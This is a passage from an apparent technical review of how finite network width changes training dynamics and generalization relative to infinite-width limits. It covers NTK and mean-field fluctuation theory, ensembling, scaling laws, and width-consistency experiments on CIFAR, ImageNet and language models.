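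In their experiment on two classes of handwritten digits, the kernel's average shift after 1,024 steps fell as 1/N, faster than the 1/√N guaranteed by Jacot and colleagues' theory.

### Wider can be better or worse

Under the NTK parameterization, finite width adds variance, but it also lets the kernel adapt to the data. *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) argued that this adaptation can make a finite network better than its infinite limit when the limit's fixed kernel is poorly suited to the task. Huang and Yau suggested that changes in the kernel during training explain why convolutional networks had outperformed their own infinite-width kernels by 5 to 6 percent.

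Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, measured the balance on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 45,000 images for training. They used three architectures:

- a fully connected network with three layers of width 2,048
- a convolutional network with eight layers of 512 channels that flattens its final feature maps into one long vector
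- the same convolutional network with pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions

Lee and colleagues trained the finite networks with the squared loss and a small learning rate. For the infinite networks, they computed the kernel for the whole dataset and solved the regression exactly, which took about 1,200 GPU-hours for the pooled architecture. The table shows test accuracy in percent under the NTK parameterization.

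| Architecture | One finite network | Average of 64 | Infinite width (NTK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 60.7 | 71.3 | 66.8 |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.6 | 85.2 | 77.0 |

For the fully connected network, averaging over networks removes almost the whole gap to infinite width. The finite-width bias is therefore close to zero, while variance lowers a single network's performance by about 12 points even at a width of 2,048. For both convolutional networks, the average outperforms the infinite limit, so the finite-width bias helps. With pooling, even a single finite network outperforms the limit. The kernel regressions had a tuned regularization strength and the finite networks had no regularization, so the comparison, if anything, favours infinite width.

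The advantage seems to come from the kernel's movement during training, since averaging exceeded the infinite-width result only when the kernel could move. Lee and colleagues also trained linearized networks, whose kernel stays at its random initial value. Averaging these networks gave 58.0 percent for the fully connected architecture and 65.5 percent for the flattened convolutional one, both slightly below the infinite-width kernels.

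Most architectures improved steadily with width, but the flattened convolutional network under the NTK parameterization did best at an intermediate width. This was not double descent, the drop in performance near the point where a model can only just fit its training set, because the networks had more parameters than they needed to fit the data at every width tested.

Ordinary training practices made the finite networks depart further from the kernel. Combining early stopping with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, raised the flattened network's accuracy from 60.7 to 75.9 percent. A comparison of widths may therefore give different results once practitioners tune the rest of the training.

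### Why the expansion fails when features move a lot

The linear network with one training example also shows the limits of calculating feature learning in powers of 1/N. Its kernel obeys dK/dt = 4γ²fΔ and its output obeys df/dt = KΔ. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

K² = K(0)² + 4γ²(f² − f(0)²).

Suppose the kernel starts at its infinite-width value, K(0) = 2, and the output starts at f(0) = 0. When the output reaches the target y, the kernel has grown to 2√(1 + γ²y²). Under the NTK parameterization with N = 10,000 and y = 1, the kernel grows by 0.005 percent, and the first correction is extremely accurate.

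At fixed γ, the growth no longer depends on N. Successive levels of the hierarchy shrink by powers of γ instead of 1/√N, and the expansion of the square root in powers of γ² converges only if γ|y| is at most 1. With y = 1 and γ = 0.3, one correction term gives a final kernel of 2.090, and the exact value is 2.088. At γ = 3, where the exact value is 6.3, adding correction terms increases the error. One term gives 11, and two give −9.3, although the kernel is a sum of squares and cannot be negative.

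A theory of strong feature learning therefore has to start from a different infinite-width limit, in which the kernel already changes during training. Finite width then causes fluctuations around the kernel's path.

### Training with noise until equilibrium

A separate line of work avoids following the kernel through time. Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*, added random noise and weight decay to every step of gradient descent. After long enough, the weights θ wander through a stationary distribution with density proportional to

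exp(−(total squared error)/(2σ²) − |θ|²/(2σ_w²)),

where the strengths of the noise and the weight decay determine σ and σ_w. This is also what Bayesian inference gives if the weights have a Gaussian prior. At infinite width, the average prediction comes from regression with the covariance of an untrained network's outputs, not with the NTK.

At finite width, the distribution over whole functions computed by untrained networks has the same kind of fourth-order correction that Antognini calculated. The average prediction shifts by an amount of order 1/N that includes a term cubic in the targets, while the infinite-width prediction is linear in them. Naveh and colleagues found that this shift is small for small datasets, grows as data are added, and then shrinks. For large datasets, it depends on the target only through the error of the infinitely wide network, so it vanishes where that network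 has no error. The result describes outputs averaged over noise and initializations, so it concerns finite-width bias rather than scatter.

In tests on a quadratic target at widths above about 500, adding the correction reduced the mean squared difference between theory and trained networks by more than a factor of ten. Below a width of about 100, the correction made the theory less accurate because higher powers of 1/N were no longer small.

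The correction also helps explain the flattened convolutional network in Lee and colleagues' table. At infinite width, such a network makes the same predictions as one that learns separate filters for every position, so it gains nothing from reusing its filters across the image. The 1/N term already differs between the two networks. Naveh and colleagues trained a convolutional network with their noisy method and found that it could outperform its infinite limit and that its outputs approached that limit as the number of channels grew.

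Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, replaced the expansion with an equation that covers strong corrections and can include all orders in 1/N. They showed that, for a large training set, the average finite network predicts what the infinite one would predict if the targets were slightly different. The shift in the targets depends on the remaining training errors, which in turn depend on the shift, so the two must be solved for together.

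They applied the theory to a linear convolutional network that takes M separate windows of S inputs each, with targets generated by a similar network with few filters. The finite network should need on the order of M + S examples per filter, while the infinite one needs on the order of M × S examples. With 50 windows of 50 inputs and one filter, that is about 100 examples against 2,500. The finite network does much better over a wide range of dataset sizes between these two. The theory agreed well with trained networks far from the infinite limit. They also found a sharp transition between lazy training and feature learning.

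The equilibrium approach provides no information about training time. It also assumes that the noise moves the network's outputs through their full range of likely values. Naveh and colleagues had numerical evidence for this assumption but no proof.

### The 1/N gap and two kinds of scaling

Most studies of test error in this period trained networks of different widths on a fixed dataset until they fitted the data. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, found that the error falls towards a plateau as the number of parameters grows, and that the gap between the error and the plateau is proportional to the number of parameters to the power −½. In a deep network the number of parameters grows as the square of the width N, so the gap is proportional to 1/N. They concluded that, for a fixed amount of computation,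 it is best to average several networks of intermediate size, just large enough to fit the data comfortably.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) argued that the 1/N gap should be nearly universal, because the loss is a smooth function of predictions whose variance is of order 1/N. By the same reasoning, the gap between training a fixed network on finite and infinite data is of order 1/P. They called both cases variance-limited scaling. To test the width prediction, they trained networks on datasets of around a hundred examples, with widths much larger than the number of examples, and subtracted the infinite-width loss. The remaining gap fell as a power of width, with an exponent close to 1 across a range of datasets, architectures and loss functions.

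In resolution-limited scaling, either the data or the model size is unlimited, and the loss falls as a power law in the other. The exponent depends on the task and is usually below 1. Bahri and colleagues explained this by assuming that the inputs lie on a surface of dimension d, which the model divides into small regions, making an independent prediction in each. Halving the size of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters or examples, so the exponent is proportional to 1/d. When one network generated the data for another, the measured exponent was close to 4/d. For d = 20, doubling the dataset would then reduce the loss by only 13 percent, while doubling the width in the variance-limited case halves the gap.

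A network has both exponents at once, as *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses. The bottleneck has the resolution-limited exponent, and the resource in surplus has the variance-limited one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers variance-limited scaling of limited relevance to language models, because developers keep increasing both model size and data. Bahri and colleagues also thought the resolution-limited case was closer to how people train real networks.

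### The sample size at which width starts to matter

Even in a wide network, a gap of order 1/N can matter if the error that remains at infinite width is small enough. That error falls as the dataset grows, so in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) fixed the width and asked how many examples it takes for the gap to matter.

They trained ReLU networks of depth 3 on random points on a sphere. The target was a polynomial of the input's position along one hidden direction. For this task, theory gives the test error of infinite-width kernel regression, which falls as 1/P². They varied the richness by rescaling the network's output. For each combination of width, dataset size, polynomial degree and richness, they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 initializations.

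With few examples, the networks followed the infinite-width curve. With more examples, the error of the lazy networks levelled off while the infinite-width error kept falling. Averaging 20 networks removed much of the excess error, so most of it was finite-width variance. The choice of training set contributed less to the variance than the initialization did.

Atanasov and colleagues defined the critical sample size P* as the number of examples at which variance over initializations makes up half of the test error. In their experiments, P* grew roughly as the square root of the width N. This is because the infinite-width error is of order 1/P² and the variance is of order 1/N, so they are equal when P is of order √N. If both constants were 1, a network of width 1,000 would reach P* at 32 examples and one of width 100,000 at 316. To stay close to the infinite-width curve, width must therefore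 grow as P², which is slower than the P³ in Huang and Yau's guarantee.

The ratio of variance to infinite-width error here is P²/N, similar to the t²/N in the random-rate example. In both cases, a disturbance whose size is set by the width becomes important because the infinite-width error keeps shrinking.

Averaging E networks divides the variance by E, so on this task P* should grow by a factor of √E, or about 4.5 for 20 networks. A single network would need to be 20 times as wide to reduce the variance by the same amount, which would take about 400 times the parameters, compared with 20 times for the average. This agrees with the advice to average several medium-sized networks.

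Atanasov and colleagues also found that regression with a trained network's final NTK closely reproduced that network's test error, so the scatter in predictions comes from scatter in the final kernels. Averaging the kernels and then doing one regression gave a lower error than averaging the predictions. The difference was large for lazy networks and negligible for rich ones.

Networks with strong feature learning had a larger P*, so the onset came later, and they outperformed the infinite-width kernel over an intermediate range of dataset sizes. As these networks train, their kernels grow mainly in the direction of the target, along a path that depends little on the initialization, so a larger share of the final kernel is signal common to all the networks rather than noise. With enough data, even these networks did worse than the infinite-width kernel, and averaging helped them too.

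The √N law is specific to this task. If the infinite-width error falls as P^(−β), the same comparison gives a P* of order N^(1/β). Realistic tasks often have β below 2. With β = 0.5, P* would be of order N², or a million examples at width 1,000. By this estimate, width starts to matter at larger dataset sizes on hard tasks, because the infinite-width error takes more examples to fall below the variance.

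Vyas and colleagues saw the opposite in online training. The estimate assumes that variance stays near 1/N for every task and that finite width adds error mainly through variance, but bias added more error than variance in the narrower networks Vyas and colleagues trained. Atanasov and colleagues also trained wide residual networks on CIFAR images, where the rich networks again did better and the lazy ones again gained more from averaging, but the evidence for the √N law comes from the polynomial experiments.

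## Fluctuations around the feature-learning limit: dynamical mean-field theory (2022 to 2023)

Expansions around a frozen kernel fail once features change a lot, so in 2023 Bordelon and Pehlevan started from the feature-learning limit and calculated how finite-width networks fluctuate around it. They used dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT). According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, physicists developed DMFT for disordered systems such as spin glasses (magnets with random interactions) and later used it to study random recurrent networks.

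### Each neuron responds only to averages

Take again the network with one hidden layer and one training example, now with |x|² equal to the number of inputs D. Gradient descent moves a neuron's preactivation h and its output weight w according to

dh/dt = γ Δ φ′(h) w, dw/dt = γ Δ φ(h).

No other neuron appears in these equations. The neurons affect one another only through the error Δ(t), which is the same for all of them. The error obeys dΔ/dt = −KΔ, and the NTK is an average over neurons:

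K = (1/N) Σᵢ [φ(hᵢ)² + φ′(hᵢ)² wᵢ²].

At infinite width, the law of large numbers turns this average into an expected value over the random starting values of h and w. The equations then form a closed loop in which the kernel's path determines the error's path, the error's path determines how a neuron with given starting values moves, and averaging over starting values gives back the kernel's path. The paths of the kernel and error are deterministic. Each neuron is an independent sample of the same random process, in which h and w start at random values and then follow the two equations above under the common error.

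Deeper networks require more averages, including the feature kernel Φ(t, s), which now compares a layer's features at two times, and a gradient kernel G(t, s), which compares the output's gradients with respect to the preactivations in the same way. The NTK is a sum over layers of products of these two kernels. A neuron's preactivation has a Gaussian part from the initial weights, a part from the weight updates and a memory part. The memory part arises because gradients travel back through the same initial weights that carried the signal forward, so a neuron's past affects its later input.

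Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, applied the same theory to networks that train on one task and then another. With one hidden layer, the first task affects the second only through the values of h and w at the switch, but in deeper networks the whole history of the first task matters.

In 2022, Bordelon and Pehlevan solved the loop numerically. They guessed the kernels, sampled many neurons, computed each neuron's path, averaged to get new kernels and repeated. About 15 rounds were usually enough for networks with three hidden layers. The solution matched the loss curves, kernels and preactivation distributions of tanh networks of width 2,500 trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. In narrower networks, the kernels were close to the theory at widths of about 500 and above. Yang and Hu had already derived the same random process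 with a different method, but the time needed for their exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of training steps.

### The probability of a training history

At finite width, the averages differ between initializations. Collect them all, for every input and every training time, in one long list q, so that a single value of q describes a whole training history. Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that the probability density of q over initializations is proportional to

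exp(N S(q)),

where the function S, called the action, does not depend on N. The width enters as a multiplier because the neurons are independent once q is given, so their contributions to the logarithm of the probability add up.

The simplest case is the earlier example of a random rate, where q was the average of the squares of N standard normal numbers. Its density is proportional to exp(N S(q)) with S(q) = ½(ln q − q), apart from a factor 1/q that hardly matters when N is large. The slope of S is ½(1/q − 1), so S peaks at q = 1. By this formula, q = 1.5 is about 0.9 percent as likely as q = 1 for N = 100, and the ratio falls to about e^(−473) for N = 10,000. As N grows, all the probability therefore gathers at the peak, which is the infinite-width value. Physicists call it the saddle point because the full calculation includes auxiliary variables along which S is not at a maximum.

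The curvature of S at the peak determines the scatter. In the example, the second derivative at q = 1 is −½, so the density near the peak is approximately exp(−N(q − 1)²/4). This is a Gaussian with variance 2/N, matching the standard deviation of √(2/N) given earlier. When q is a long list, the second derivatives form a matrix, and the covariance of q across initializations is Σ/N, where Σ, called the propagator, is minus the inverse of that matrix.

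Σ/N also gives the average squared deviation from the infinite-width value, up to terms of order 1/N². The shift in the average of q depends on the third derivatives of S as well, so it is harder to calculate.

### Where the noise starts and how it spreads

Inverting the second derivatives of S directly gives little insight. Bordelon and Pehlevan wrote the result as

Σ = D⁻¹ κ D⁻ᵀ,

where D⁻ᵀ is the transpose of D⁻¹. (This D is a matrix and has nothing to do with the number of inputs.) A short argument leads to the same form. Let F(q) be the value that the averages would take if infinitely many neurons responded to a history q. The infinite-width solution satisfies q∞ = F(q∞). With N neurons, the averages also contain sampling noise ε, so q = F(q) + ε. For a small deviation δ = q − q∞, this becomes

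δ = F′δ + ε, or Dδ = ε with D = 1 − F′.

The covariance of ε is κ/N, where κ measures how much individual neurons' contributions vary when the neurons respond to the infinite-width history. The matrix D describes how the noise spreads. For example, if a quantity feeds back on itself with F′ = −1, then D = 2 and the deviation is half as large as the noise, whereas if F′ = ½, the deviation is twice as large as the noise.

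In a deep network, noise in one layer's feature kernel passes forward to the next layer, and noise in the gradient kernels passes backward. Both affect the NTK, which affects the errors at all later times, and the errors drive the neurons in every layer. Earlier work with the action, including Bordelon and Pehlevan's own, did not treat the errors as separate variables, because at infinite width they follow from the kernels. At finite width the errors fluctuate too, and their fluctuations change the kernels.

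The result is an expansion in 1/N that holds for any richness γ. Here γ determines how far features move and N determines how much networks differ from one another, whereas in expansions around a frozen kernel both effects depend on N.

### One mode in the kernel regime

The kernel regime has the simplest fluctuations, because the kernel is random but constant in time. Consider a single eigenmode with eigenvalue λ at infinite width and target y. As γ goes to zero, the random starting output would become very large, so Bordelon and Pehlevan subtract it, and the error starts at y. Let δK be the deviation of one network's kernel from λ. To first order, the deviation δΔ of its error obeys

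d(δΔ)/dt = −λ δΔ − δK y exp(−λt),

and the solution is δΔ = −δK y t exp(−λt). The variance of δK is κ/N, so

Var Δ(t) = κ y² t² exp(−2λt)/N.

The table shows the result for κ = 4, y = 1, λ = 1 and N = 256.

| Time t | Error at infinite width | Standard deviation at N = 256 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.046 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.034 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0042 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 0.00034 | 1 |

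The standard deviation is largest at t = 1/λ and then shrinks. The infinite-width error shrinks faster, so the relative deviation keeps growing, as t√(κ/N). Width must grow as t² to keep it constant over longer training. The first-order calculation is valid only when the relative deviation is small, so it fails when t is of order √N, here around t = 8. The failure is already beginning at t = 5 in the earlier random-rate example, where κ = 2. For N = 100, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0048 at that time, but the exact value is 0.0061.

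For a single mode, the failure has little practical importance, because almost no error is left by then.

The mean error shifts as well. If finite width changes the mean kernel by K¹/N, the average squared error is

y² exp(−2λt) × [1 + (2/N)(κt² − K¹t)].

For ReLU networks with one training example, K¹ is zero because the mean of K(x, x) has no finite-width correction, as Guillen and colleagues showed. Half of the excess then comes from finite-width variance and half from finite-width bias, so averaging many networks would remove only half of it. If K¹ is positive, finite width helps at first because the average network learns faster, but it hurts once t exceeds K¹/κ. If K¹ is negative, which Bordelon and Pehlevan suspect is typical, finite width hurts throughout. Variance between initializations is the leading effect of finite width on the predictions, as Bordelon and Pehlevan write in the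 2024 version of their study, but variance and bias both contribute to the squared error at order 1/N.

Bordelon and Pehlevan also propose a better calculation for long training. They write the error as Δ = y exp(−r), so that dr/dt = K. In the kernel regime r = Kt, so a deviation in the kernel changes r in exact proportion. For the random rate at t = √N, treating r as a Gaussian variable with variance κt²/N gives the correct large-N ratio of e between the average error and the infinite-width error, while expanding the error to first order in 1/N gives a ratio of only 2.

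### Error that leaks into slower modes

With many modes, kernel noise also mixes them. At infinite width, a target that lies entirely in one eigenmode produces error only in that mode. At finite width, the kernel has a small random entry δK_kl connecting modes k and l, and error in mode l creates error in mode k:

δΔ_k(t) = −δK_kl y_l [exp(−λ_l t) − exp(−λ_k t)]/(λ_k − λ_l).

If mode k is the slower one, this error remains after mode l has been learned. Suppose the target lies in a mode with eigenvalue 1, and another mode has eigenvalue 0.1. For Gaussian features, the variance of the entry connecting the two modes is the product of their eigenvalues divided by N, so at N = 256 its standard deviation is 0.020. At t = 5, the typical error in the slow mode is 0.013, twice the infinite-width network's remaining error. At t = 20, it is 0.003, while the infinite-width error is about two billionths.

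So the relative deviation can grow much faster than t√(κ/N) when a task has fast and slow modes. Real targets usually already have some component in the slow modes, which masks part of the leak. Averaging over many networks also removes most of the leak, because δK_kl is as often positive as negative.

Bordelon and Pehlevan checked the equations for many modes against 500 ReLU networks of width 100, trained on ten random examples with γ = 0.05. The theory accurately predicted the variance in each mode and the total variance. Because the mixing depends on the gaps between eigenvalues, the modes with the largest variance were not simply those with the largest eigenvalues or the largest share of the target.

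### Feature learning reduces the scatter

To test the theory at higher richness, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 tanh networks with one hidden layer of width 256 on a single example and recorded the prediction for one test input. Squared deviations from the infinite-width solution fell as 1/N for every quantity they tracked, and the theory closely matched the measured variances.

The variance of the training error rose and then fell to zero as the networks fitted the example. With more feature learning, it peaked earlier and at a lower value. The variance of the test prediction did not return to zero, but it levelled off lower in networks with more feature learning. In the kernel regime, the training output grows at a rate KΔ and the test output at a rate K⋆Δ, where K⋆ is the kernel entry connecting the test input to the training example. The final test prediction is therefore y K⋆/K.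 Some variance remains because this ratio differs between networks and further training does not change it.

In the linear network from the previous section, feature learning reduces the variance of the kernel. The kernel starts at K(0), which has mean 2 and variance 4/N. If the network's output starts near zero, the kernel ends training at √(K(0)² + 4γ²y²), and its variance is then 4/(N(1 + γ²y²)) to leading order. The table gives the values for y = 1.

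| γ | Final kernel at infinite width | κ at the end of training | N × variance of the final kernel | Relative scatter at N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 12 | 2 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 76 | 0.4 | 0.6% |

The scatter is smallest at γ = 3, where the expansion around the frozen kernel fails.

The noise source κ rises with γ because a few neurons that start by chance in a favourable direction grow much more than the rest. The kernel's variance still falls, so the reduction must come from D. A network whose kernel starts out larger reduces its error sooner, which leaves less error to drive further kernel growth, so kernels that start out smaller catch up. Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same pattern in the tanh networks, where κ increased with γ while the final variance of the NTK decreased.

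Networks with smaller kernels take time to catch up. Midway through training, networks with larger kernels have made more progress on the task, so their kernels have grown more and the differences between networks temporarily widen. Consistent with this, the measured variance of the NTK rose before it fell.

Feature learning slows the growth of relative deviations in the training error but does not stop it. Once the kernel has settled, the error decays exponentially at a rate that still differs slightly between networks. In the linear example, each further halving of the error adds 1/(1 + γ²) as much relative deviation as in the kernel regime, which is half as much at γ = 1 and a tenth as much at γ = 3.

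### More examples and more input dimensions

With P training examples, the error on each example fluctuates by order 1/√N, so the variance adds an amount of order P/N to the total squared error. Bordelon and Pehlevan derived this for linear networks with one hidden layer and whitened data, in which every pair of inputs is orthogonal. They kept the total squared size of the targets fixed as P increased.

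At infinite width, the vector of P outputs moves straight towards the vector of targets, and the other P − 1 directions play no part. At finite width, the outputs start with random components in those directions, and random kernel entries move them further from the straight path. The starting components each have variance 1/(γ²N). For γ = 1, N = 256 and P = 64, these variances add up to about a quarter of the squared length of the target vector. Doubling γ reduces the total to about a sixteenth of the squared length.

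In this model, finite-width bias adds an amount of order 1/N to the training error regardless of the number of examples P, so variance dominates when P is large. Both corrections increase the error. The calculation agreed with simulations when P was well below N but failed when P was comparable to N, because terms of order (P/N)² and higher were no longer small.

A similar result holds for online training when the inputs are Gaussian and the target is a linear function of them, so the network has to learn one direction among D input dimensions. The equations are the same as for whitened data, with D in place of P and the loss on new data in place of the training error, which gives a variance of order D/N. Unlimited data does not remove this variance, so a narrow network can still learn more slowly than a wide one. Richer training again lowered the variance, and the first-order theory remained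 accurate at larger values of D/N.

This calculation uses the exact average gradient over all possible inputs. Real online training estimates the gradient from a small batch at each step, which adds noise. Bordelon and Pehlevan cite other work which found that, among networks with one hidden layer, narrow ones were also more sensitive to that noise.

Whitened data and isotropic Gaussian inputs are unfavourable cases because they vary equally in all the irrelevant directions. In images or text, a few directions usually account for most of the variation, so estimates based on the number of examples or inputs may overstate the scatter.

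### Deeper networks

Before training, random deviations build up from layer to layer. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated these deviations during training for linear networks with three hidden layers and one training example. Feature kernels accumulated variance from the first hidden layer to the last, and gradient kernels accumulated it from the last to the first.

Greater richness widened the gap in variance between the layers' feature kernels. It could also raise the peak in the variance of the training error, whereas with one hidden layer it lowered that peak. But the kernels grew more than their fluctuations did, so their relative scatter fell. By the end of training, the variance of the NTK divided by its squared mean was lower in richer networks. A rich deep network may therefore depart considerably from its infinite-width limit during training but end close to it.

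### Large learning rates

The equations so far assume very small training steps. Each step of size η multiplies the error of a single mode with a constant kernel K by 1 − ηK. If K is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the error grows and switches sign at every step. Earlier experiments had shown that the largest eigenvalue often rises during training until it reaches this threshold, then hovers around it without training diverging, a behaviour called the edge of stability.

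Oscillations at the threshold might magnify small differences between networks. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested this on linear networks with one hidden layer of width 500, trained on one example with y = 1. With very small steps, the kernel would end at 2√(1 + γ²), so large steps bring it to the edge of stability if η√(1 + γ²) > 1. For η = 0.5, this requires γ above about 1.7.

In the richer networks, the average kernel rose to 2/η and oscillated around it, as the infinite-width equations predicted. The variance between networks fell during training, both above and below the critical richness, and kept falling after the kernel reached this threshold. This is probably because the threshold depends only on the learning rate, which is the same for every network, so the kernels move towards a common value. The result covers only one example and one mode, and networks with many competing modes may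 behave differently.

### What the calculation leaves out

The derivation is rigorous by the standards of theoretical physics. It assumes S is smooth enough to expand around its peak, and a mathematical proof would need further assumptions. Rigorous bounds on the gap between finite and infinite networks exist mostly for simpler settings.

The memory and computation required are a more immediate obstacle. A kernel that compares P examples at T training steps has T²P² entries, so their covariance matrix has of order T⁴P⁴. For ten examples and 100 steps, that is a trillion numbers, or eight terabytes at double precision, and the calculation has to invert a matrix of that size. Networks with one hidden layer avoid the problem because their equations involve the kernel at only one time. In deep linear networks, all the variables are Gaussian, so the action has an explicit formula. Most of the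 tests used these two kinds of network.

Unless N is much larger than PT, even the infinite-width solution takes at least as much compute as training a real network. The theory is therefore more useful for studying how fluctuations depend on width, time, richness and data than for predicting the loss of a particular large model.

The leading-order correction may also not be accurate enough for realistic training, in which the number of examples far exceeds the width. When Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks on all of CIFAR-10, narrow networks learned more slowly even after averaging, and at small widths the slowdown no longer scaled as 1/N.

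## 2023: trained networks of different widths agree early and diverge late

The slowdown that Bordelon and Pehlevan saw on CIFAR-10 remained after they averaged the outputs of networks that differed only in initialization, so variation between initializations cannot be its main cause. They trained depth-6 ReLU convolutional networks at richness γ = 0.2, with eight initializations at each width N. Wider networks did better on both training and test images, both individually and when the eight outputs were averaged.

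To measure the slowdown, Bordelon and Pehlevan fitted each ensemble's training loss to C exp(−R_N t), where R_N is the rate at which the loss decays. If finite width shifts the mean NTK by an amount of order 1/N, then R_N should differ from its infinite-width value by a term proportional to 1/N. The fitted rates were linear in 1/N at large widths, but at widths of about 100 and below, a 1/N² term was also needed. On a smaller subset of CIFAR-10, the 1/N term alone described the rates well, which suggests that the larger dataset caused the higher-order corrections.

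A small difference in learning speed makes the relative gap in loss grow during training. If a narrow ensemble learns 5 percent more slowly than a wide one, its loss is 12 percent higher when the wide ensemble has reduced its own loss tenfold, and 41 percent higher after a thousandfold reduction.

After Bordelon and Pehlevan rescaled the time axis by R_N, the training losses of all the ensembles fell on a single curve, so the narrow networks had followed nearly the same course as the wide ones, but more slowly. (*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics* (2025) reports a related regularity in the loss curves of whole families of models.) The average kernel's alignment with the test labels, which measures how well the kernel suits the task, also varied with width.

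The variance between networks was higher for wider networks at the same training step, because they had learned more by then, but consistently lower at the same ensemble accuracy. Raising γ reduced the variance between networks of width 64, as the theory predicts, but hardly changed their accuracy over the range of γ that Bordelon and Pehlevan tried.

### How wide is wide enough?

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so these networks saw the same images many times. Vyas and colleagues mostly used online training and a wider range of tasks. They scaled their networks with μP and used the widest network they trained as a stand-in for the infinite-width limit. For images, N was the number of channels. For transformers, it was the embedding dimension, the length of the vector that represents each word or word fragment.

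The table shows the widths at which they found the loss curve nearly the same as the widest network's.

| Task | Network | Training | Width close to the widest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, small images | ResNet-18 | One pass, 20,000 steps | About 128 |
| ImageNet, photographs | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with heavy random alterations to the images | Near 512 |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles | Four-layer transformer | One pass | About 4,000 |

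ResNet-18 is a standard convolutional network with residual connections. The ImageNet runs used about a million photographs, and random alterations to them made repeated passes resemble fresh data. The transformers learned to fill in masked words.

Vyas and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need wider networks. The ordering in the table supports this, but the three experiments differed in more than difficulty. The CIFAR-5m networks used gradient descent with momentum, and the ImageNet networks used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The language experiment also used a different architecture. The widths are rough because Vyas and colleagues called a quantity consistent if its values beyond some width all lay within a small interval, and they did not specify how small.

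All three widths are within the range that practitioners use. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has a width of 12,288. That width alone doesn't mean GPT-3 is close to its infinite-width limit, because the width needed to match the limit increases with training time, and GPT-3 trained on far more text than one pass over Wikitext-103.

### Agreement in predictions and features

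Two networks can have the same loss and still make different mistakes, so Vyas and colleagues tracked the logit of the correct answer on individual test examples. This logit is the raw score the network gives the answer before converting scores to probabilities. For a given photograph or hidden word, it followed nearly the same path during training in all sufficiently wide networks. Across the test set, the typical distance to the widest network's logits shrank steadily with width, as did the distance between the logits of networks of successive widths.

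To check whether some of that distance came from the networks' random initial outputs, Vyas and colleagues set the outputs to zero at the start of training on ImageNet, and the distances barely changed.

The networks also developed similar features. In the last block of the CIFAR-5m networks, the distribution of preactivations across neurons started out Gaussian and became clearly non-Gaussian during training, ending with almost the same shape at every large width. The feature kernels approached those of the widest network as width increased. In the kernel regime, neither the distribution nor the kernels would have changed much during training, so these networks agreed with one another while learning features. Dynamical mean-field theory predicts this kind of agreement.

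In the transformers, Vyas and colleagues compared attention matrices, which determine how much each position in a text draws on every other position. These matrices also became nearly identical at large widths. The preactivations stayed fairly close to Gaussian after training, but their mean and spread changed in a consistent way.

When a network trains with large learning rates and small batches, its loss jumps up and down from step to step. Early in training on CIFAR-5m, even these jumps occurred at the same steps and had similar sizes across widths. The sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, rose to a similar value at each width and then fluctuated around it.

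None of this held under the standard parameterization. On CIFAR-5m, the loss spiked at different times in networks of different widths, and some widths trained successfully at a learning rate that failed for others. On Wikitext-103, the chosen learning rate was too high for the widest transformers, whose loss stayed flat. An experimenter who widens a network under this parameterization could easily mistake the effect of a badly scaled learning rate for an effect of width.

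Vyas and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that infinite-width feature-learning networks could help explain behaviour such as in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its input. Because networks of different widths have similar kernels and attention matrices, they plausibly acquire such abilities in similar ways, at least while their predictions also agree.

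### The widths separate one after another

On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the narrower networks gradually fell behind the widest one, starting with the narrowest. Vyas and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-2-style transformers trained on 2.5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of C4, a large collection of web text, but they lacked the computing resources to study that case in detail. Throughout online training, wider networks had lower loss than narrower ones at the same step.

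A formula with two terms reproduces much of this pattern. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) found that the test loss of residual convolutional networks trained online on CIFAR-5m is close to the sum of a term that falls as a power of training time, t^(−a), and one that falls as a power of width, N^(−b). Early in training, the time term is so much larger that networks of all widths have nearly the same loss. The width term becomes noticeable when the two are comparable, at a time proportional to N^(b/a). If a and b were equal, a network twice as wide would follow the infinite-width limit for twice as long.

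The formula gives networks of different widths a constant difference in loss, but they start with almost none, so it cannot hold from the first step. In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) measured how the difference grows by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under μP. They used a network of width 4,096 to approximate infinite width. Over ten passes through the data, the gap in training loss grew as a power of time with an exponent above 0.6, which means that doubling the training time increased the gap by at least half. The gap in the largest eigenvalue of the NTK grew roughly as t², so it roughly quadrupled with each doubling.

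These networks were trained on the same images repeatedly, and repetition alone can widen gaps in training loss. The measured exponents may therefore not apply to online training.

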